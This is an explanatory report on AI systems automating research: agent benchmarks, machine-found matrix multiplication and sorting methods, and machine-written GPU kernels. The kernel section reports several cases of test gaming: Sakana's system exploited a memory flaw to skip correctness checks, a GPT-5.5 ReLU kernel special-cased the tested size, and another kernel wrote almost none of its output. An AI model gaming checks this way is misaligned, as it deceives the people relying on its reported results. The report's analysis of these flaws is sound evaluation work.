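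Prime Intellect gave 18 models up to eight days each on the speedrun, with eight GPUs per run. It suspects that the agents in its earlier tests lacked new ideas partly because they focused too much on existing submissions. It has no strong view on whether methods found this way would work in real model training.

In a broader test, agents now do better than experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight research tasks, such as training a language model or choosing its training text. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt has 40 hours on one GPU. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

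A model's efficiency is the GPU time the best expert needed to reach a score, divided by the GPU time the model needed to match it. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency at reaching a good result has doubled about every three months. But the quality of their final results, measured as improvement over a simple baseline, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no clear acceleration.

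Finding improvements is also easier on these tasks than in much real research, because each experiment quickly gets a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling real improvements from noise. Those experts first measured how much repeated runs differed and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

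### Predicting results before training

A searcher who could predict results would need far fewer trials. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks. They gave a model the description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones from the same attempt, and asked it to predict the score. They measured the error as

$$\frac{|\text{predicted score} - \text{actual score}|}{\text{average change between successive earlier scores}}$$

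and capped it at 2. Simply repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.56. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21, because of noise. The best models had closed half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

Predictions this good show that something about an untested design indicates its score. But the model always had at least two earlier results, which made the task easier than picking a winner before any training. *TastyBench* comes closer to that harder task by asking models to judge research approaches in advance. However, it measures success by the growth of a paper's citations, and a popular idea doesn't necessarily work.

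### Refinements and inventions

None of these projects found anything comparable to the Transformer. The best designs from ASI-Arch mostly added gates and convolutions to DeltaNet. A language model classified only 6.6% of the ideas in ASI-Arch's 105 successful designs as original, compared with 10.1% across all its designs. It attributed most of the rest to published papers or earlier experiments in the search. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent also rediscovered several known results, including that deeper networks can beat wider ones of the same size.

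Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas more systematically. They had a language model classify 540 final submissions by whether they tuned a known method, combined known methods, modified a component or invented a new one. None counted as an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts. Of the human experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known methods, 8% modified a component and none invented anything. Forty GPU-hours may be too little for a new idea to improve results.

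Both searches for linear models had little chance of finding a new basic kind of computation, because their instructions had them start with an existing design and look for a better version of the same kind. Network size was probably not the obstacle, since even ASI-Arch's smallest networks used about 100 times the compute at which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already clear.

ASI-Arch also ran few experiments for such a rare event. If all 1,773 had been independent attempts to find something as good as the Transformer, their failure would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate was below about one in 590. Human researchers published thousands of papers on language-model architecture between late 2023 and late 2026 without replacing the Transformer either.

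## Machine-discovered methods for matrix multiplication and sorting

None of the automated searches described so far invented a new basic kind of network, but AI systems have found methods for matrix multiplication and sorting that people had missed for years or even decades. Network designs are harder to score, because researchers have to train each network and the result is noisy. A computer can check exactly, in a fraction of a second, whether a method for multiplying matrices is correct, and the score can simply be the number of multiplications it uses.

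### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices. Each entry of a product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. For 2-by-2 matrices, for example, the top left entry is $c_{11} = a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}$. There are four entries with two multiplications each, so the ordinary method takes eight. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

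$$\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}) & &
\end{aligned}$$

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12} &= m_3+m_5\\
c_{21} &= m_2+m_4 & c_{22} &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6
\end{aligned}$$

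The second entry is the easiest to check. Adding $m_3$ and $m_5$ gives $a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22}$, and the two middle terms cancel.

The method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it isn't worthwhile for a single pair of small matrices. But the entries can themselves be matrices. To multiply two large matrices, a program cuts each into four blocks, computes seven products of blocks, and uses the same method for each of those. Doubling the size then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight. For matrices with $n = 2^k$ rows and columns, the number of multiplications is

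$$7^k = n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}$$

With 1,024 rows and columns, that is 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) explains that additions don't change the exponent because adding two blocks takes far less work than multiplying them. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, is the smallest power of $n$ that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to.

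### AlphaTensor

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a game. They described matrix multiplication by a tensor, here a three-dimensional block of zeros and ones. Its three sides list the entries of the first matrix, the second matrix and the product. The block has a 1 wherever multiplying two particular entries contributes to a particular entry of the product. A single multiplication in a method like Strassen's corresponds to a simple piece $u \otimes v \otimes w$. The lists $u$ and $v$ specify which entries to add together before multiplying, and $w$ specifies where the result goes. A method with $R$ multiplications is a way of building the whole block from $R$ pieces:

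$$\mathcal{T}_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)} \otimes v^{(r)} \otimes w^{(r)}$$

The player starts with the full block and subtracts one piece per move, losing a point each time. If the block is all zeros after $R$ moves, the pieces form a correct method with $R$ multiplications that needs no further testing.

The game is difficult because most versions of it allow more than $10^{12}$ moves at each step, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, the three lists have 48 entries in total, so there are $2^{48}$ (about 280 trillion) possible moves, far too many for random search to work. Finding the smallest number of pieces is also NP-hard in general, and nobody knows the fewest multiplications needed for 3-by-3 matrices.

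DeepMind's AlphaTensor used a neural network to suggest moves and to estimate how many more were needed. Because building a block from random pieces is easier than taking one apart, the team made five million practice puzzles with known answers. The system also tried the same problem in about 100,000 equivalent forms, since solving any one of them is enough.

After a week of training, AlphaTensor had found a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 that uses 47 multiplications. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 49, and nobody had improved on that in 50 years. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did not beat 49 for this size, but it reduced the multiplications needed for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76.

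AlphaTensor also found over 14,000 essentially different ways to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic, where people had known only one. There are many such methods, but they are such a tiny share of the possible sequences of moves that random sampling could not find them in practice. The result supports Gwern's point about worst cases, since a search beat the best human solutions to a problem that is NP-hard in general.

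### AlphaDev

DeepMind used a similar game for sorting. Programs that sort long lists repeatedly call short routines that sort a few numbers, and engineers had already heavily optimized these routines. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system called AlphaDev to write such routines one processor instruction at a time. AlphaDev earned rewards for routines that put numbers in the right order and that used few instructions or ran quickly.

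| Routine | Instructions, human benchmark | Instructions, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Sorts exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sorts exactly 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Sorts up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 |
| Sorts up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 |
| Sorts up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |

One saving comes from a step where the standard routine computes the smallest of three numbers $A$, $B$ and $C$. An earlier step has already made sure that $B$ is no larger than $C$, so computing the smaller of $A$ and $B$ gives the same result with one fewer instruction.

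Cutting instructions doesn't always speed up a program by a similar amount. When AlphaDev optimized the measured running time of routines that sort up to three, four or five numbers, it cut that time by only 4% to 6%. The routines for exactly three, four and five numbers went into a standard library for the programming language C++, the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. They made sorting up to 70% faster for lists of five numbers but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000, presumably because most of the time needed to sort a long list goes to other steps.

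Mankowitz and colleagues also compared AlphaDev with a search that makes random edits to a program and usually keeps those that improve it. Starting from nothing, this search never found the best routines for sorting exactly three, four or five numbers, and found no correct routine for the harder tasks with variable length. In the worst case it tried 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev tried at most 12 million. But when it started from a nearly optimal human program, the search matched AlphaDev on the three fixed-length tasks. It therefore worked only when it started near a good design, because farther away a single wrong instruction can ruin a program.

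The team proved that sorting three numbers takes at least 17 instructions in their instruction set, so AlphaDev's routine is as short as possible. They ruled out about $10^{32}$ shorter programs in just over three days, using shortcuts to avoid checking many of them. The same proof is infeasible for four or more numbers.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each needed a game built for one kind of problem. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) replaced the game with a general loop in which language models edit code. The system keeps a population of programs, has a language model modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually provides (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). According to Google DeepMind (2025), a fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer but deeper suggestions.

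AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for matrix multiplication methods, rather than writing the methods directly. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that across 54 combinations of matrix sizes, these programs matched the best known method in 38 and beat it in 14. The most widely known result is a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications, which works for ordinary numbers and not only modulo 2. Applying it recursively gives an exponent of $\log_4 48 \approx 2.79$.

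The method used complex numbers, which take more work to multiply than real numbers. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) found a symmetry that converts it into a method whose coefficients are all fractions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a version with smaller rounding errors. Once a search has found a good method, people can apparently find better variants of it quickly.

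AlphaEvolve has also saved Google computing power. Google DeepMind reports three results:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centers recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.
- A better way to split up large matrix multiplications made one important kernel 23% faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. (A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip.)
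- Changes to a kernel that computes attention made it up to 32.5% faster.

The second result implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an unlimited speedup of it would have saved no more than that.

### Forty years with one method

While these systems looked for methods for small matrices, mathematicians had been lowering the upper bound on $\omega$ by more abstract means. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* that all these improvements over the past 40 years used one technique, the laser method.

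| Date | Upper bound on $\omega$ | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.808 | Strassen |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | Laser method |
| 2023 | 2.371866 | Laser method |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | Laser method |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Laser method |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Laser method, with AlphaEvolve |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI's model |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI's model |

The August 2026 result shows how hard further improvement had become. The bound comes from solving a large optimization problem. Dupont and colleagues reformulated this problem, which let them increase the number of adjustable values from about 25,000 to 7 million, and used AlphaEvolve to improve their optimizer. The bound fell by 0.00016, and AlphaEvolve accounted for about 40% of that reduction.

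Less than two months later, an internal OpenAI model lowered the bound by 0.12 to 9/4, about 28 times as much as the laser method had lowered it since 1990. The proof takes a different approach, using polynomial multiplication. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), part of the difference is that the laser method discards many blocks of a calculation to keep the rest from interfering with each other, while the new proof keeps them all and loses only a fixed factor of five. Much of the rest of the proof relies on older mathematics, including a theory that Strassen published in 1988.

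### How the faster method works

The original proof is 13 pages long and shows that faster methods exist without constructing one. Within weeks, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave explicit versions. The sketch below follows Pass.

A polynomial such as $3 + 2z + 5z^2$ can be written as a list of its coefficients. Multiplying a polynomial by a number is therefore the same as multiplying a list of numbers by that number, which is the simplest case of matrix multiplication. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains that this makes polynomials useful for multiplying matrices, because multiplying polynomials takes surprisingly few steps. Two polynomials with $a$ and $b$ coefficients need only $a+b-1$ multiplications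 of numbers, rather than $ab$.

Suppose a program has to multiply one polynomial $A$ by $c+1$ others, $P_1$ to $P_{c+1}$. It can first combine neighboring ones into $c$ new polynomials, $E_j = P_j - zP_{j+1}$, and multiply only those by $A$. If it then shifts the results and adds them up, everything in the middle cancels:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{c} z^{j-1} A E_j = AP_1 - z^{c} AP_{c+1}$$

When $c$ is large enough, the two products on the right don't overlap, so the program can read off $AP_1$ and work out the others one by one. This gives $c+1$ products from $c$ multiplications, but each $E_j$ is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials, which cancels out the saving.

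The next step produces the real gain by using the empty positions between the two products on the right. The program multiplies another polynomial $Q$ by a symbol $\varepsilon$ and adds one coefficient of the result to each $E_j$. This puts the middle part of the product $AQ$ into the empty positions without making the $E_j$ any longer, so the program now gets $c+2$ results from $c$ multiplications. The $\varepsilon$ keeps the extra result separate from the others, and a standard technique removes $\varepsilon$ at the end.

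If the original polynomials have $c/3$ coefficients each, the number of results grows by a factor of $1+2/c$, while the inputs grow by $1+3/c$. Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies both factors. Further steps let each product have its own left-hand polynomial and spread the saving over all the dimensions of a matrix. The result is a fixed recipe for multiplying matrices of blocks, which a program applies repeatedly just as it does Strassen's. For any whole number $c$ of at least 2, the exponent can come as close as desired to

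$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}$$

At $c=2$ the exponent is 3, no better than the ordinary method. At $c=10$ it is 2.367, below the record of August 2026. As $c$ grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches $3/2 \times 3/2 = 9/4$.

Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, and Amanov and colleagues soon extended the result to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the same ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4, which left open whether some other method could.

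### The lower bound

On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can multiply $n \times n$ matrices with an exponent below 9/4. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, the lowest value possible, since any method has to produce $n^2$ entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the 111-page argument. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds would make the network smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist. OpenAI also wrote a proof of the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

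The theorem also shows that, for every $n$, multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. Earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of $n^2$, such as $2.5n^2$, which the new bound exceeds only when $n$ is above 625. For 4-by-4 matrices, it shows only that at least 12 are needed, while the best known general method uses 48 multiplications. The bound has the exact exponent, but it doesn't settle how many multiplications are needed at the small sizes that AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve searched.

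Running time also depends on the constant factor, which the exponent leaves out. One version of the method with 48 multiplications takes about $10.8\,n^{2.79}$ operations, compared with $2n^3$ for the ordinary method, so it needs fewer only when $n$ is above roughly 3,400. A more efficient version takes about $7\,n^{2.79}$, which lowers the threshold to about 420. Pass calls the constants for the method with exponent 9/4 enormous, and that method will not make any existing chip faster.

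### What carries over to network design

From 1990 to August 2026, the bound on $\omega$ fell by only 0.004, even though a much larger improvement was available through a different approach. Like the keep-or-revert agents, the laser method refined its previous result at each step. Its slow progress was a sign that the method was nearing its limit, not that the bound was. Researchers have published thousands of papers without replacing the Transformer. They could also be working within an approach that is nearing its limit, or the Transformer could be close to the best design, and their lack of success doesn't show which.

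This example was also selected from many attempts. *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives figures from OpenAI's public collection of these proofs. The model received about 4,000 research questions, and the collection contains 730 manuscripts in 375 series. Each selected result took an average of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro's standards. People hear most about the problems where the model succeeded. In many of the others, there may have been little to find, or the model may have had no way to find it.

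The methods carry over to neural network design less well than the lesson about slow progress. AlphaDev could try 12 million programs because each test was quick. At five minutes per trial, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, the same number of experiments would keep one GPU busy for 114 years. Exact scores also prevent luck from being mistaken for progress, which can happen with noisy training runs. A recipe that saves one multiplication in a small matrix is certain to save work in larger ones, while an advantage in a small network may shrink or disappear at larger sizes.

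OpenAI's model made the jump to 9/4 by reasoning from an exact definition of the problem, without testing candidates. No comparable definition exists for how well a network will predict English text after training, so a model can't yet prove that one architecture needs less compute than another. For the same reason, nobody knows of a floor like 9/4 for network design. The floor in a scaling law is a limit on the loss, not on how efficiently a better design could approach it.

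Some parts of AI development allow quick, nearly exact tests. Machine-written kernels are the clearest example, because a new kernel only has to produce the same output as the old one in less time.

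## Machine-written GPU kernels

Rewriting a kernel changes only how the GPU carries out a network's calculations. A GPU has a large, slow memory and small, fast memories beside its processors. A kernel's speed depends heavily on how much data it moves between the large memory and the small ones.

Suppose a kernel multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, at two bytes per number. If it fetched a whole row and a whole column from the large memory for every entry of the product, it would move 275 gigabytes, which takes an Nvidia H100 about 82 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's top speed. Programmers close most of this gap by tiling, or cutting the matrices into blocks that fit in the fast memory. With blocks of 128 by 128, the kernel uses each number 128 times per fetch, so it moves 128 times less data.

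Fusing kernels also reduces memory traffic. Suppose a network adds a constant to every number in a large array, sets the negative results to zero and then rescales everything. With three separate kernels, each one reads and writes the whole array. A fused kernel does all three steps in one pass, with a third of the traffic.

The best choices differ from chip to chip, and experts can take years to find them. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that FlashAttention, the first fast kernel for attention, appeared five years after the Transformer. Adapting it to Nvidia's next generation of chips took two more years.

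Timing a kernel takes seconds, but checking that it is correct is harder. Testers usually run the old and new code on a few random inputs and compare the outputs. They have to allow small differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. A kernel can therefore pass the test and still be wrong, unlike AlphaTensor's multiplication methods, which a computer can check exactly.

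### The first scores on KernelBench

KernelBench has 250 tasks. In each, a language model receives code written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and has to write a faster program with the same output. One hundred tasks contain a single operation, another hundred contain a short sequence that a kernel could fuse, and 50 contain a whole network. A program counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on five random inputs. The score is

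$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and each term is 1 if program $i$ is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the baseline, and 0 otherwise. So $\text{fast}_1$ is the share of tasks where the program is correct and faster than the baseline.

With one attempt per task, DeepSeek-R1, the best model of early 2025, beat PyTorch on 49 of the 250 tasks. It won on 12% of the single operations, 36% of the sequences of operations and 2% of the networks.

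The models found better kernels when they could revise their earlier attempts. When R1 could revise its work over ten rounds, using error messages and timings, its score on the sequences rose from 36% to 72%. Ouyang and colleagues also compared revision with independent attempts on two other models, allowing ten attempts each way, and revision did better in five of six cases. More attempts didn't always help, as DeepSeek-V3 failed to write a correct program for any of 34 convolution tasks, even with 100 independent attempts at each.

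### How the baseline changes the result

By 2026, agents could write correct kernels for nearly every task. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports correct kernels for all 250 tasks. How much faster these kernels run depends on what they are compared with.

PyTorch normally runs each operation separately. Its compiler, torch.compile, fuses operations automatically and is usually harder to beat, although its fixed overhead slows down some very small tasks. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels. The system produced correct programs for 98.8% of the tasks and beat torch.compile on 96.8%. On tasks that involved a sequence of operations, its programs were 2.8 times as fast as the compiler's.

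Even ordinary PyTorch can be an unfairly slow baseline. On recent Nvidia chips, one setting runs matrix multiplications on much faster units with a negligible loss of accuracy. KernelBench's standard baseline leaves it off. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned this setting on and also tested each program on larger, smaller and negative inputs. GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its programs were slower on average.

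*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) compared GPT-5.6's kernels with the fastest of three baselines, one of which was the compiler. It confirmed speedups on 22 of 56 single operations, with a median of 1.235x.

| Model or system | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, one attempt | Ordinary PyTorch | Faster on 20% of tasks |
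| DeepSeek-R1, one attempt | torch.compile | Faster on 30% of tasks |
| CUDA Agent | torch.compile | Faster on 96.8% of tasks |
| GPT-5.5, best of five attempts | Ordinary PyTorch | 1.43 times as fast on average |
| GPT-5.5, best of five attempts | PyTorch with the faster setting, stricter tests | 0.88 times as fast on average |
| GPT-5.6 | Fastest of three | Faster on 39% of single operations |

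An average below 1 understates how useful the kernels are, because a programmer can keep PyTorch's version wherever it is faster. GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch's on 53% of tasks, though it had no chance to revise them. It did better with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the faster units by default. With those, its kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's on the sequences.

Lower precision can also inflate a speedup. *CuTeGen* (2026) found that a rival system had switched to less precise arithmetic in 24% of the cases where it reported a gain.

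Adjusting the settings of a finished kernel helped little. Agarwal and colleagues tried 12 tile configurations on each of nine kernels and gained 1.2% overall. Larger gains came from reorganizing the work. When multiplying two triangular matrices, for example, GPT-5.6's kernel skipped the half of the output that is always zero. For a recommendation task, GPT-5.6 combined eight table lookups into one kernel that ran 6.9 times as fast as the baseline.

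### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels for Nvidia chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat ordinary PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those 186, and matched or beat torch.compile on 149. For a few operations, it reported speedups of 50 times or more over ordinary PyTorch. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes Sakana's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x".

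Outside users tried and failed to verify the speedups. Within days, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit of this kind, in which the kernel does nothing and the test reads memory that still holds the original program's correct answer.

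That September, the team released a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels with varied inputs and starting conditions and covers the calculations for both training and running a network. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also reports results for a later version of the team's system on 200 of the original tasks. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when the team excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. On the new benchmark, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch.

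Other searches have found different flaws. In the version of KernelBench that Zhang and colleagues tested, the random inputs were all positive, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input whenever the array was the size used in the test, for an apparent speedup of 374 times.

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem with softmax, an operation that turns each row of numbers into proportions. In one task the rows were so long that every correct value was about 0.0000025, but the test allowed errors of 0.01, so an output of all zeros would have passed. One kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup.

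Such results can come from selection alone. A genuine kernel can't exceed the limits of the chip, but a false one can appear hundreds of times faster and so outrank every genuine one. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the test, a search through 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one that does, and picking the fastest candidate then means picking a false one. A search that tries more candidates, or better ones, therefore needs a better test.

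The chip's limits also help catch false results. Multiplying the two matrices with 4,096 rows takes an H100 at least 0.138 milliseconds, so any faster time must be an error. Mathematical properties provide another check. The proportions in each softmax row must add up to 1, but Agarwal and colleagues caught another false kernel in which they added up to 384.

### Kernels in production

*FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with high benchmark scores often become slower in the software companies use to serve language models. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) drew its tasks from records of more than 10,000 chips at work and gave them to six coding agents. None wrote kernels that matched those already in use, and the best agent reached 10.7% of the estimated hardware limit.

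Agents have done better in a contest with a narrower target. At a 2026 conference on machine learning systems, one team entered kernels written entirely by agents. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team won the fully automated category for Gated DeltaNet kernels and came second in the agent-assisted category.

Meta is one of two companies that have reported large savings from searches built around their own systems. Its *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that searches a tree of hundreds of candidate kernels, using measurements of what slows each one down. On Nvidia chips, the agent raised the number of requests an advertising model could handle by over 60% compared with a strong baseline that already used torch.compile and the chip makers' own libraries. On Meta's own chips, it sped up the training of an advertising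 model by over 25%. These gains cut the time per unit of work by at least 37% and 20%, respectively. Meta also says that work that took experts weeks now takes hours.

Meta's models leave unusual room for improvement. *KernelEvolve* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains that the models use over 200 operations just to prepare data, many of which no standard library covers. If a chip lacks a kernel for even one of these operations, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay. A new kernel can therefore make a chip usable for a model, in addition to making it faster.

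The clearest report for language models is OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to run its models, and found calculations that the system could do in advance, run in parallel or skip. Together with other kernel work by the model, this cut the cost of serving users by 20%. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the saving came from the kernels alone.

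GPT-5.6 Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on the architecture of a small helper network that proposes words for the main model to check. The resulting improvements made text generation over 15% more efficient, so here an automated search for a better design reached production.

### Amdahl's law

A faster kernel speeds up only part of the work. Suppose it takes a share $f$ of the running time and becomes $s$ times as fast. The rest still takes $1-f$ and the kernel now takes $f/s$, so total time falls by

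$$1 - \left(1 - f + \frac{f}{s}\right) = f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

This is Amdahl's law. For AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, it gives a share of about 5%:

$$f = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 0.053$$

When kernels run one after another, the time saved on each adds up. If training consisted entirely of such kernels and a search made each one 23% faster, total training time would fall by 19%.

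Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of running time that generated kernels could plausibly improve. They left out large matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention, for which experts have already written very fast kernels. The last column below follows from Amdahl's law with an infinitely large $s$.

| Network | Share open to improvement | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion weights, in use | 8.9% | 1.10 |
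| Language model, 14 billion weights, in training | 16.1% | 1.19 |
| Language model, 14 billion weights, in use | 16.8% | 1.20 |
| Recommendation model, in training | 41.9% | 1.72 |
| ResNet-50, in use | 46.1% | 1.86 |
| ResNet-50, in training | 55.3% | 2.24 |
| Recommendation model, in use | 58.2% | 2.39 |

The language models would save only about 1% of their running time with GPT-5.6's success rate and median speedup on single operations. The recommendation model would save 8.6% of its running time in use, because GPT-5.6 did better on recommendation tasks. This difference helps to explain Meta's large gains.

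OpenAI's 20% is more than the language models in the table could save even if the improvable kernels took no time. But OpenAI's model also removed unnecessary work, and OpenAI's systems may divide their time among kernels differently. The assumption that matrix multiplication can't be made faster is also too strict, since AlphaEvolve's 23% came from a matrix multiplication kernel.

But some kernels can hardly be made faster. In training the model with 14 billion weights, the optimizer must move about 88 gigabytes at every step. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that moving that much data takes 59 milliseconds at a realistic memory speed, and the existing kernel already took 56. Only a different optimizer or number format could make the optimizer's part of the step much faster.

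Machine-written kernels have a modest direct effect on AI progress. At Ho and Whitfill's rate of a threefold efficiency gain each year, a 1% saving in training is worth about three days of progress, and a 20% saving would be worth about two and a half months. Developers can make such savings repeatedly, but only until their kernels approach the limits of the chip.

Faster kernel writing may help more by making new designs easier to test. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) calls kernel writing a concrete bottleneck in AI development. A new architecture has to compete with Transformers whose kernels experts have tuned for years, so a good design can look worse than it is because its code is slow. Canon layers, for example, initially lost part of their advantage because of slow code. If agents can write good kernels for an unfamiliar design within hours, researchers can judge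 it by its actual training time much sooner than they could with attention.
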